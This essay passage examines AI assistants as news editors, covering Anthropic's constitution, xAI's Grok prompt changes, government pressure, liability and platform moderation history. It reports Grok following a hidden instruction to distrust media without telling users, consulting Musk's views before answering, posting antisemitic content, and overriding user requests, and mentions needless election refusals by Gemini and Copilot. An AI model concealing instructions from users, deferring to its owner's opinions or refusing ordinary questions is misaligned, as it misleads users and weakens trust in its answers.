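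The public also can't see some of Anthropic's guidance. Askell and colleagues say that the company may give Claude guidelines on how to weigh search results of differing reliability, and that it may use some guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely. For a news answer, guidance on weighing sources is a central part of editorial policy. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, welcome the constitution's openness but complain that it says little about where such guidelines come from or how they rank against one another. They also ask how loyalty to Anthropic might affect Claude's answers to researchers critically examining the company. The constitution partly addresses this by telling Claude not to privilege Anthropic's interests when helping people, though Claude must also avoid harming the company's reputation.

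Mor and colleagues point out that choosing between precise rules and broad standards decides who holds power. Whoever writes a rule settles the matter in advance, while a standard leaves the decision to whoever applies it. Anthropic mostly prefers standards, and Claude applies them. This helps with stories nobody foresaw but makes a bad answer harder to challenge, because a critic can't point to a specific rule that Claude broke.

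### Grok and Elon Musk

Grok is the best-documented case of an owner intervening in an assistant's politics. Elon Musk, who founded its maker, xAI, has publicly complained about Grok's answers. It is also hard in this case to distinguish the owner's decisions from employees' mistakes or the model's tendencies.

In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without approval. Babuschkin also wrote, in a post since deleted, that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

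Three months later, Grok told users that its creators had instructed it to accept "white genocide" as real. As the Future of Life Institute recounts, xAI apologised, reversed the change and again blamed an unauthorised modification by an employee. The explanation may be true both times, but it isn't very reassuring, because it means that one person could change the political content of a widely used product without a colleague's agreement, and that xAI had not fixed this after the first time.

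xAI made the next change officially, after Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" over an answer about political violence and promised to fix it. The May prompt already included an instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In early July, xAI went further and told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". In Willison's copy of the prompt, the next sentence is "No need to repeat this to the user."

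That instruction requires the assistant to distrust a whole class of sources without saying so. The distrust is defensible, since reporters have opinions and an assistant should separate them from facts, but the prompt included no similar assumption about politicians, companies or posts on X. A user whose answer discounted newspaper commentary would not have known that xAI had required this unless they had read the published prompt.

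Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison's best guess was that the new lines in its prompt had caused this, including an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The software developer Ian Bicking objected that a small change to the prompt couldn't make other companies' models behave this way, so something in xAI's wider approach to safety must have contributed. xAI blamed different instructions, including a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that these were missing from the prompt history xAI had published, so the public had been reading an incomplete set.

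Grok 4, released that same week, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. When someone asked about US immigration policy, its visible reasoning showed it looking for Musk's views. The Decoder reports that it didn't do this when asked about the best type of mango, and that its system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, because xAI had made it, searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction to rely on "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

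If that explanation is right, an owner can influence an assistant's politics without giving an order, because a model that can identify its owner may look up the owner's opinion. Reading the system prompt would not reveal this. Outsiders found it in this case because they could see Grok's searches.

The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its prompt, from May to July 2025. The Decoder reports that by 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, which suggests that a prompt can move a model only so far from its training. A version for businesses that ran without these instructions answered more neutrally, which is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the shift.

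Another of Grok's published instructions reverses OpenAI's order of authority. If a user tries to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok may ignore the user's restriction and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" (quoted in The Decoder). This can stop people from extracting a one-word endorsement and presenting it as Grok's opinion, but it also lets Grok override a user's request based on the company's idea of what is non-partisan.

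It is unclear how much of Grok's current policy is public. The Future of Life Institute credited xAI in late 2025 with regularly releasing its prompts in full, but Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. In October 2026, Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* reported on a study by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University in which Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 races. The researchers also found that some of the queries contained extra instructions that the user could not see.

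The study does not show that those instructions produced the recommendations. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so its searches and the conservative sources it found seem to have mattered a lot. OpenAI's model leaned the other way. Few people ask an assistant whom to vote for, but the result is consistent with NewsBench, where Grok was the only one of four models whose fairness failures leaned right. To find out why, an auditor would need the published prompt, the hidden instructions and a record of the searches.

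### Governments and the editorial line

Governments also try to influence what assistants say about politics. They have used purchasing, investigations and licensing, and each government says its aim is to protect the public.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as such an agenda. Its stated aim is to give the government reliable AI, and it requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to collect documents from vendors, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

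The order covers only what the government buys, and a buyer can reasonably ask for accurate software. It also lets companies show compliance by disclosing system prompts and test results, which would help outsiders if the companies also published them. But the order defines neutrality partly by naming one side's ideas as the threat. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to worry more about offending the administration than about offending its opponents, and it may not want to maintain a separate model for everyone else.

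It is harder to establish how far the order has changed public assistants. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, describes companies adapting to the purchasing rules while accusations of bias become a business risk. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. But Anthropic had begun training Claude for even-handedness in early 2024, well before the order, and Fortune corrected the article to say so. Political pressure may have influenced when the company made its announcement, even if it didn't lead to the policy.

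Pressure can also reach an assistant through the firms that rate its sources. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from NewsGuard as part of an investigation into whether advertisers and rating groups had coordinated boycotts of certain outlets. The FTC says it is protecting competition. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for ratings protected by the First Amendment. Agreements among competitors to boycott a business can be illegal, so the FTC has a legitimate subject to investigate. But an investigation is expensive even for a firm that has done nothing wrong, and a rating firm that fears another one may hesitate to give a low rating to an outlet with powerful allies. An AI company that buys the ratings would pass on the effects of that pressure even if the government never contacted it.

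China controls the editorial line more directly, by requiring official approval for chatbots. The stated purposes of its 2023 rules are national security, the public interest and citizens' lawful rights. The rules call for companies to make generated content more accurate and reliable, and require it to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard tests for this by requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should.

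The second limit is sensible by itself, since it discourages the needless caution that made Gemini and Copilot unhelpful about elections. But the Chinese state approves the service and decides what counts as a threat, and users can't see the list of questions. Both governments say they want accurate answers, but China's has much more control over companies. A company in the United States can refuse the government's terms and lose it as a customer, or challenge the terms in court, while a company in China that refuses can't legally offer the service.

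### Who is liable for a false answer

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects internet platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, because it does not treat a platform as the publisher of information provided by someone else. Whether this covers an AI assistant depends on who provided the text. The law does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content, and an assistant writes its own answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not protect generative AI. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that AI-written content goes beyond what the law covers, though his remark was not a ruling.

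A company could still argue that its assistant only repeats what websites say. The argument is strongest for an exact quotation and weakest for a claim that appears on none of the cited pages. Most news answers fall in between, because they combine and reword several reports. A company whose assistant acts as a neutral conduit therefore has the best claim to immunity, though careless summaries, like those Apple's software produced of the BBC's alerts, would greatly weaken that claim.

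Even if an AI company has no immunity, the person harmed still has to win a defamation case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia radio host sued after a journalist using ChatGPT received an invented claim that the host had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had been warned that ChatGPT could make mistakes and had not believed the claim. The court also found insufficient evidence that OpenAI was at fault and no damages for the host to recover. The journalist never published the accusation, so the case is a weaker guide to how courts would treat an error that thousands of people read and believe.

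The ruling gives the company an awkward incentive, because a general warning not to rely on the assistant's answers helps protect it, but the product is useful only if people do rely on them. If the assistant showed better evidence and stated its confidence accurately, it would deserve more trust, but the company might find it harder to argue that no reasonable reader would take the assistant's statements as fact.

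The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its assistant falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. Correcting the falsehood was clearly justified, but the settlement gave one participant in political disputes a role in shaping the assistant's editorial line. A Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, sued Google over a statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River claims it lost customers as a result, which would be the kind of damage missing in the Georgia case.

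German law gave a faster remedy in September 2025, when a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely stated on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. Campact could find the answer and prove its wording because it was public. Both are much harder when the conversation is private.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess risks to media pluralism, undergo yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties cover Google Search, including its AI summaries. They apply to a separate assistant only if the European Commission designates it, which the Commission can do for a search service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. The European Media Freedom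 Act gives news outlets some protection when very large platforms restrict their content, but it was written for platforms that carry whole articles, and an assistant can avoid ever citing a newspaper without removing anything.

Britain has approached the problem mainly through competition law. In October 2025, its competition regulator gave Google a special status in search that lets the regulator impose rules on the company. The decision covered AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the regulator proposed letting publishers keep their work out of the AI summaries without disappearing from ordinary search results. This would help publishers bargain, but it could leave the summaries with fewer good sources. British ministers can intervene in takeovers of news organisations to protect the range of voices, but an assistant can become a major source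 of news without taking one over.

### How the press answers for its mistakes

Newspapers and broadcasters, like AI assistants, have owners with opinions and an editorial line. They differ in how easily outsiders can see that line and respond to it.

| | Newspaper | Public broadcaster | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the line | A named editor and a publisher | Named editors and a board with public duties | A company, usually with no named editor |
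| Where a complaint goes | The editor, a press council where there is one, or a court | The broadcaster, then often a regulator | A feedback form, or a court |
| What competitors can do | Read a story and contradict it | Watch a report and contradict it | Test the assistant, without seeing users' answers |
| What an outside auditor can examine | Everything published | Everything broadcast | Answers to the auditor's own questions |

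In February 2025, Jeff Bezos, who owns the Washington Post, publicly told its opinion section to defend personal liberties and free markets, and the section's editor resigned. Readers could judge the change and cancel their subscriptions. Grok was instructed to assume that media opinions were biased and not to mention that assumption. This instruction was also public, but people had to know where to look, and no editor's resignation drew attention to it.

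Complaints bodies let people object to coverage without going to court. The Independent Press Standards Organisation, which handles complaints about most large British newspapers, can order a correction and decide how prominently it appears. But publishers fund the organisation, and some major newspapers, including the Guardian, don't belong to it. Someone unhappy with the BBC's response to a complaint can go to Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator. The United States has no national press complaints body, and its constitution makes a compulsory one very unlikely. Still, when someone complains about a newspaper article, both sides can read it.

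An AI company could copy much of this. It could name a person responsible for its news policy, accept complaints from the subjects of its answers as well as from users, and publish its decisions. It could also keep a dated record of every change to its instructions, including those for search, and let auditors compare the record with the prompts in use. The comparison matters because published prompts can be incomplete. xAI's left out the ones the company later blamed. Competition can't replace these steps, because users rarely ask several assistants the same question and won't switch assistants over a slant they haven't noticed.

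The cautious gatekeeper makes few claims, so it needs the fewest of these checks on its errors, but it should have to explain its refusals, as the Oversight Board has urged. Companies also often have a legal incentive to take this position, since a refusal rarely defames anyone.

The neutral conduit needs outside checks on which sources it picks. Arguably, it needs the most accountability of the three, because it presents its choices as if nobody had made them. But when it attributes claims properly, readers can at least complain to the editor of the outlet that made them.

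The transparent authority needs the most outside checking. It tells people in its own voice which side is right, so nobody else is responsible for the verdict, and an owner who changes its instructions can change what it calls true in every conversation at once. Showing sources and reasons lets a reader dispute one answer, but it doesn't reveal whether the company told the assistant to distrust newspapers or whether the assistant looked up its owner's opinion first. A company that wants its assistant to rule on the news should therefore publish the instructions behind those rulings and let outsiders test whether the published version is complete.

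## What social platforms learned from judging news

Social platforms had to decide how to treat doubtful news long before AI assistants did. Journalists, legislators and courts have since examined many of those decisions, so what went wrong is better documented.

### Facebook's Trending Topics

Facebook introduced Trending in 2014 as a list of subjects that people were discussing on the site. An algorithm picked out unusually popular topics, human curators vetted them, and a second algorithm showed each user the approved topics most likely to interest them. John Thune, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was concerned that Facebook's public descriptions of an objective algorithm could mislead users, according to the committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*.

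In May 2016, two anonymous former curators of Facebook's Trending Topics alleged in Gizmodo that staff had kept out conservative topics and outlets and had inserted political stories that users weren't discussing (LSE, 2016). Facebook investigated itself and found no systematic bias. *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics* (Stretch, 2016) reported that curators had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates, though the company could not rule out isolated misconduct or unintentional bias.

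Equal approval rates don't rule out bias, because curators could approve the same share of each side's topics and still be stricter with one side's better stories. Facebook also acknowledged that its guidance before July 2015 had sometimes delayed or blocked topics that major news organisations had not covered, according to Benton's *Chairman Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias*. A curator with no political motive who followed that guidance could still hold back stories that began on small conservative sites.

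Facebook responded by relying less on judgment. It stopped using lists of news outlets to assess topics, and on 26 August it laid off the editorial team. Facebook's *Search FYI* explained that more automation would let Trending cover more topics in more countries and leave its staff "fewer individual decisions" to make.

Within days, Trending promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. The story stayed up for hours, according to Engadget's *Facebook highlights false news story in its trending topics* (2016). People had also checked the topic, and Facebook told CBS News that they had mistakenly thought the story was legitimate, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder*.

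*Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald, describes how the new reviewers worked to a much looser standard than the curators they replaced. The curators had to verify topics independently and could reject the article the software had attached to a topic. The reviewers had to accept nearly any topic with at least three recent articles, whatever the source, so three websites copying the same hoax could be enough.

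The Post logged the stories that trended on four accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September. It found five fake stories and three "profoundly inaccurate" ones. It probably missed others, since Facebook personalised the list. Nobody had made the same count before the layoffs, so the audit can't show how much worse Trending had become, although the looser rule makes some decline likely. Facebook closed the feature in 2018, when it accounted for less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers, according to *Removing Trending From Facebook* (Hardiman, 2018).

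This episode mostly counts against acting as a neutral conduit. Facebook tried to escape a charge of bias by judging less, and its reviewers then had no good way to keep out hoaxes. Thune accepted that private companies may hold their own views, and he wanted transparency rather than regulation. Facebook could therefore have answered his complaint by openly describing the curators' work, without dismissing anyone.

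### The Hunter Biden laptop story

On 14 October 2020, just under three weeks before the US presidential election, the New York Post published emails from a laptop said to belong to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Facebook and Twitter both limited the story without declaring it false. A Facebook spokesman said the company was "reducing its distribution" until fact-checkers could examine it (Fortune, 2020). Twitter blocked links to the story and ordered the Post to delete its tweets about it.

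Twitter claimed to be enforcing its rules on hacked material and private information. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021), law enforcement agencies had warned the company throughout 2020 that foreign states might hack and leak campaign material, and Twitter had heard rumours that one such leak would involve Hunter Biden. Users could still discuss what the articles said if they didn't link to them.

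Yoel Roth, who led the team that enforced these rules, had recommended the milder step of stopping Twitter's algorithms from promoting the story. But the policy on hacked material included no such option, according to *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD* (2023), so Twitter applied it strictly and blocked the links. Twitter admitted its mistake about a day later. It would now label hacked material unless the hackers or their associates posted it, according to Wagner's *Twitter pulls back on key policy after N.Y. Post firestorm* (2020). Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, called blocking links with "zero context" unacceptable. The Post refused to delete its tweets and did not get its account back until 30 October, according to DW's *Twitter backs down in NY Post Hunter Biden row* (2020).

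The story spread widely despite the restrictions. It drew 2.59 million interactions on the two platforms that week, more than double the next biggest story about either candidate, according to Axios' *NY Post story goes massive on social media despite crackdowns* (2020). Shares nearly doubled after Twitter began suppressing it, according to the media intelligence firm Zignal Labs, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Twitter’s ban almost doubled attention for Biden misinformation* (2020). The White House was also promoting the story, so this doesn't prove that the block caused the increase.

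Later evidence supported the laptop's authenticity. CBS News' *Copy of what's believed to be Hunter Biden's laptop data turned over* describes a forensic review that found no tampering in a copy of the data given to the FBI. The Washington Examiner's *Hunter Biden’s silver laptop shown to courtroom during gun trial* (2024) reports that an FBI agent vouched for the laptop in court that year. But some copies that circulated later appeared to contain added data. CBS also reported that the laptop had produced no direct evidence that Joe Biden benefited from Hunter's business dealings.

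Whether the emails were real, whether someone had hacked them and whether they proved wrongdoing were separate questions. Blocking a link could not distinguish between them, but an assistant could have done so in a few sentences. On the first day, it could have told users what the Post had published, that the emails still needed independent authentication, and that officials had warned of such leaks but nobody had shown this was one.

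Republicans suspected that Twitter had acted to help Biden. Fortune (2023) reported that former executives conceded the mistake but denied that Democrats or law enforcement had pressured them. Although the decision wasn't a good one, the Federal Election Commission found no reason to believe that Twitter had broken campaign finance law by making an illegal contribution. It accepted Twitter's explanation that its motives were commercial.

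Facebook demoted the story while it waited for fact-checkers. This was closer to what a cautious gatekeeper would recommend, but it also worked badly. The fact-checkers never rated the story, so Facebook eventually stopped demoting it, according to Fox News' *Facebook censors Babylon Bee over satire piece about Dem senator*. Mark Zuckerberg later wrote that the company should not have demoted it. Pringle (2024) reported in *Zuckerberg blasts Biden administration for pressuring Meta to censor COVID content* that Facebook no longer demotes stories while it waits for fact-checkers. A company that has its assistant wait for confirmation should decide in advance when the wait ends.

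Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, argued in comments quoted by Verdict that platforms may stop hackers from using them as the first outlet for stolen or forged material, but should not block a story that the press has already published. An assistant that answers from news reports will nearly always be dealing with stories that are already published.

### Claims that Covid-19 was man-made

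In March 2020, Facebook sent theories about where Covid-19 came from to fact-checkers instead of removing them, because they didn't directly lead to physical harm, according to its *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020). On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, it began to remove the claim that the virus was "man-made or manufactured". On 26 May it stopped removing the claim, citing investigations into the virus's origin. Both announcements are in Rosen (2020), *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a page that Facebook kept updating.

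Facebook's rule against claiming that the COVID-19 virus was man-made lasted 107 days. Facebook had listed the claim as "debunked" alongside the claim that vaccines don't work, although the evidence about the two was very different. When the rule took effect, a WHO team was still in Wuhan investigating the virus's origin. That August, most US intelligence agencies judged with low confidence that the virus was probably not genetically engineered, and two thought the evidence was insufficient either way. So even if the claim was probably false, nobody had debunked it. It was also easy to confuse with the separate theory that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory.

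This case is a warning for the transparent authority. Facebook relied on respected experts and published its reasons, but it overstated what the experts knew and removed posts on that basis. An assistant can overstate evidence in the same way by writing "debunked" where "unlikely, on limited evidence" would be accurate. Facebook handled the reversal fairly well. It published a dated notice above the original rule, so anyone could compare the two, but it didn't say in the notice whether it would restore the removed posts.

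In July 2021, Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, asked colleagues why the company had removed the claims instead of demoting or labelling them. One replied that the company had been under pressure from the Biden administration and others, and added, "We shouldn't have done it," according to Reason (2023). That reply doesn't show how much the pressure mattered. The rule began only 19 days after Biden took office, and Facebook had been expanding its list of banned claims since the previous year. In a 2024 letter, Zuckerberg called the pressure wrong but accepted that the decisions were Meta's own. The White House replied that it had encouraged responsible action and that companies should make their own choices.

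The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials over the removal of posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing to seek an injunction, because they had not shown that officials were likely to cause them future harm. It did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate, which made it hard to trace a particular removal to the government. Someone who doesn't know what an assistant left out would probably find it even harder to show that the government was responsible.

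### From fact-checkers to Community Notes

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and adopt Community Notes, a system developed by Twitter, now X, in which users write and rate corrections. Mark Zuckerberg argued that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. The programme ended that April. Facebook had reduced the distribution of posts that fact-checkers rated false, whereas a Community Note adds context to a post without reducing its distribution.

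The case against fact-checkers was mainly about their legitimacy, because there is good evidence that their labels work. In 2024, Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants and found that warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were still 12.9% and 16.7%. But a high proportion of the false posts in the experiments had labels, which platforms rarely manage. Earlier work by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that labelling some false stories can make the unlabelled ones seem more credible.

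Facebook's own figures are impressive but harder to interpret. In March 2020, it put warnings on about 40 million Covid-19 posts, using software to find copies of claims covered in roughly 4,000 fact-checking articles. Rosen reported that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post. But Facebook did not report how often people open similar posts without a warning, so the figure doesn't show how much the warnings reduced viewing.

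Community Notes tries to earn trust by requiring agreement among people who usually disagree. X's original method predicts how each person will rate a note:

> predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so nobody has to declare a party. If people with one viewpoint like a note and others don't, the software attributes most of the note's support to that shared viewpoint. The helpfulness score measures the support that remains, and the note appears only if that score is high enough.

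Suppose left-leaning raters outnumber right-leaning ones by four to one. One note satisfies 90% of the left-leaning raters and 10% of the right-leaning ones, and another satisfies 65% of each group. In a simple vote, the first note wins by 74% to 65%. The adjustment has roughly the effect of counting the two groups equally, which would give the first note 50% and the second 65%, so the second would win.

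This protects notes from a partisan majority, but it also keeps most of them from appearing. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of notes written on X between January 2021 and March 2025 were never published. Those published in 2025 took an average of 14 days to appear, down from more than 100 in 2022. Some unpublished notes were wrong or unnecessary, but others weren't. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, studied 283 misleading posts about the US election for which users had proposed accurate notes. On 209 of them, or 74%, no note was visible to all users.

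In a 2025 PNAS study, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that attaching a note to a post reduced later reposts by about 46%. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

Meta's version started slowly. In September 2025, the company reported that more than 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes and that 6% of these had been published. That is about 900 notes across Facebook, Instagram and Threads in roughly five months, far fewer than the 40 million warnings of March 2020, though the comparison is not a fair one because those warnings covered the whole world during an emergency and included many copies of the same claims.

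Meta presented Community Notes as a way to stop acting as a judge. But the system still applies an editorial rule, publishing notes that people with opposing views accept. This works better for a misleading photograph than for a disputed election, where one side may reject a correct note.

### Neutral rules with uneven results

Fact-checkers were accused of bias partly because platforms penalised conservatives more often. In a 2024 Nature study, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues tested whether this disparity was evidence of bias. They examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users who had shared a pro-Trump or pro-Biden hashtag in October 2020. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the pro-Trump accounts and 4.5% of the pro-Biden ones.

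The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This held when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the sites, and even when only Republicans did. A rule against sharing such links would therefore have penalised more Trump supporters even if Twitter had applied it fairly. Mosleh and colleagues did not establish why Twitter suspended each account, so they can't rule out bias, but they do show that unequal suspensions aren't enough to prove it.

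Replacing the experts did not remove the imbalance. In 2025, Thomas Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that Community Notes on X flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. This result can't be due to a panel of left-leaning fact-checkers, because the notes needed support from raters with different viewpoints.

Likewise, an assistant that corrects one party's claims more often is not necessarily biased. An auditor can't tell from the totals alone, and should check whether the assistant would have corrected the other party on the same evidence. But users usually can't see the totals or the rule for making corrections. Even a fair company will look biased to the side it corrects more, but if it publishes the rule in advance, that side can test whether the assistant follows it.

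### How far the comparison holds

The platforms' methods have only rough equivalents in an assistant's answers, because a platform hosts other people's speech, while an assistant answers questions in its own words.

| Platform's method | Nearest equivalent in an assistant | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or block a post | Refuse the question or leave the claim out | The platform silences a speaker, while the assistant withholds information from a user |
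| Demote a post | Mention the claim late or rely on other sources | A poster may notice falling traffic, but a user has nothing to compare |
| Add a warning label | Explain the doubt beside the claim | The assistant writes both the claim and the warning |
| Publish a Community Note | None in a private conversation | Other people can't see the answer to correct it |

The objection that editorial judgment silences other people is weaker for an assistant than for a platform. When Twitter blocked the Post's story, it stopped a newspaper and its readers from sharing it. An assistant that declines to repeat a rumour doesn't stop anyone else from publishing it. But an assistant is also more responsible for a falsehood in its answer than a platform is for one in a user's post, because a platform can leave a post up without endorsing it, whereas an assistant chooses the words even when it passes on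 someone else's claim.

Not everyone accepts such a sharp distinction. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, also decided in 2024, a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Sean Cooksey, a Republican member of the Federal Election Commission, argued that Twitter had acted as a publisher when it limited the laptop story, according to The Daily Beast. If they are right, platforms were already exercising editorial judgment, and the platforms' record is more relevant to assistants. Publishers could also object that an assistant millions of people rely on can bury their reporting as effectively as a platform can.

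The backlash over the Hunter Biden laptop story is probably the part of the platforms' experience that applies least to AI assistants. Users could see that Twitter had blocked a link, while an assistant's omissions happen in private conversations. An AI company that suppresses a story therefore gets less attention, but it also doesn't face the public anger that made Twitter reverse its decision within about a day. Grok's replies on X are a partial exception, because other users can read and contradict them.

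The evidence on labels applies only partly to AI assistants. A correction from an assistant might be more welcome than a label, because the person asked whether the story was true, whereas a label interrupts someone who was only scrolling. But people in Martel and Rand's experiments saw verdicts attributed to fact-checkers, and in the 2023 experiment on AI fact-checks, a language model's verdicts helped people less than human ones did.

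The case for graduated responses also applies well to AI assistants. Twitter had no intermediate step for the laptop story, and Facebook removed a claim about Covid-19 that it could have labelled. An assistant can treat each claim in an answer separately, so it has less reason to limit itself to repeating or suppressing a whole story. A company also remains responsible when it hands decisions to software, as Facebook found with Trending, because someone still has to decide what the software should accept.

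An AI company could borrow the principle behind Community Notes by asking people with opposing views to rate its answers to common questions. This could work for recurring disputed questions whose answers stay useful for months, such as whether a voting method is secure. It would be too slow for breaking news, such as a report that a minister has resigned, and raters' approval should not override good evidence about what happened.

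## What people trust, what they want and how far answers move them

An AI company that let users rate its answers would give the public a say in its editorial line. This would work well only if people trust assistants for good reasons and approve of answers that inform them. Surveys and experiments offer some evidence on both conditions.

### Who uses assistants for news

The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its Digital News Report 2026. The report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* found that 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier. The rate was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

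The chapter's other figures describe several different groups of people, so they are easy to confuse.

| Finding | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Trust most news most of the time | 37% | All respondents |
| Trust news from chatbots | 20% | All respondents |
| Trust news from chatbots | 44% | People who use chatbots for news |
| Trust news from chatbots | 17% | People who don't |
| Always or often click through from a chatbot to a news source | 4% | All respondents in 27 markets, including those who never use chatbots for news |

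The low overall trust in chatbots mostly reflects the views of people who don't use them for news. Users may trust chatbots more because they have had good experiences, or because people who distrusted chatbots never started using them. Neither explanation would mean that the answers are accurate. Users can't easily tell whether they are, since even the journalists in the European broadcasters' study sometimes needed hours to check a single answer.

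*More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that 4% regularly click through to sources and that 44% of chatbot users trust chatbots. Only 9% of respondents in the 27 markets surveyed used chatbots for news, so if the 4% is a share of all respondents, roughly four in nine users click through regularly. The 4% is the figure most likely to mislead, because readers may take it as a share of users, like the 44%, and conclude that 96% of users rarely open a source.

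People say they do this, but they probably overstate it, since participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment rarely checked citations. Still, it is encouraging that chatbot users are more likely than search or social media users to say they click to verify the news or learn about its source.

The use of AI chatbots for news varies a lot between countries. The Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 14% of people use them this way in South Korea and 4% in the UK, the lowest of any country surveyed. Growth has stalled in the United States, although Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults now use chatbots for some purpose. Use for news is highest at the political extremes, at 16% of people who are very left-wing and 15% of those who are very right-wing. The Reuters Institute attributes this to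 their greater interest in news.

### What people say they want

In the same survey, 45% of people preferred news sources without a particular point of view, 22% preferred sources that share their own view, and 15% preferred sources that challenge it, according to the Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?* People mostly thought that others should follow the same preference, so it seems to be a principle for them and not only a taste.

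In 24 markets, at least half of respondents wanted sources without a point of view, and in another 16 this was the most common answer. In seven of the other eight, including several populous countries in the Global South, the most common answer was a source that shares the respondent's view. An assistant that followed local preferences would therefore behave differently in different countries.

Defenders of the neutral conduit can cite the 45%, but the question was about news sources in general. It also doesn't distinguish the neutral conduit from the transparent authority, since a source with no political point of view can still tell readers that a rumour is false.

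How people use chatbots is better evidence of the role they want an assistant to play. Across 45 markets, 42% of those who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, 34% ask for summaries and 30% ask for simpler versions. A third (33%) ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a source is, which an assistant acting as a strict conduit would decline to do. This use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People there may benefit most from a second opinion on their newspapers, but they may also be harmed most if a government influences the assistant as well as the press.

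In the same survey, 35% of users also say they turn to chatbots for news partly because they can get an answer to any question, which is a reason to avoid refusals. Choosing a candidate may be an exception. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 Americans, found that 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide their vote in the midterms. That doesn't mean they would want it to refuse other people. Caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of registered voters in a May poll planned to seek political information from chatbots.

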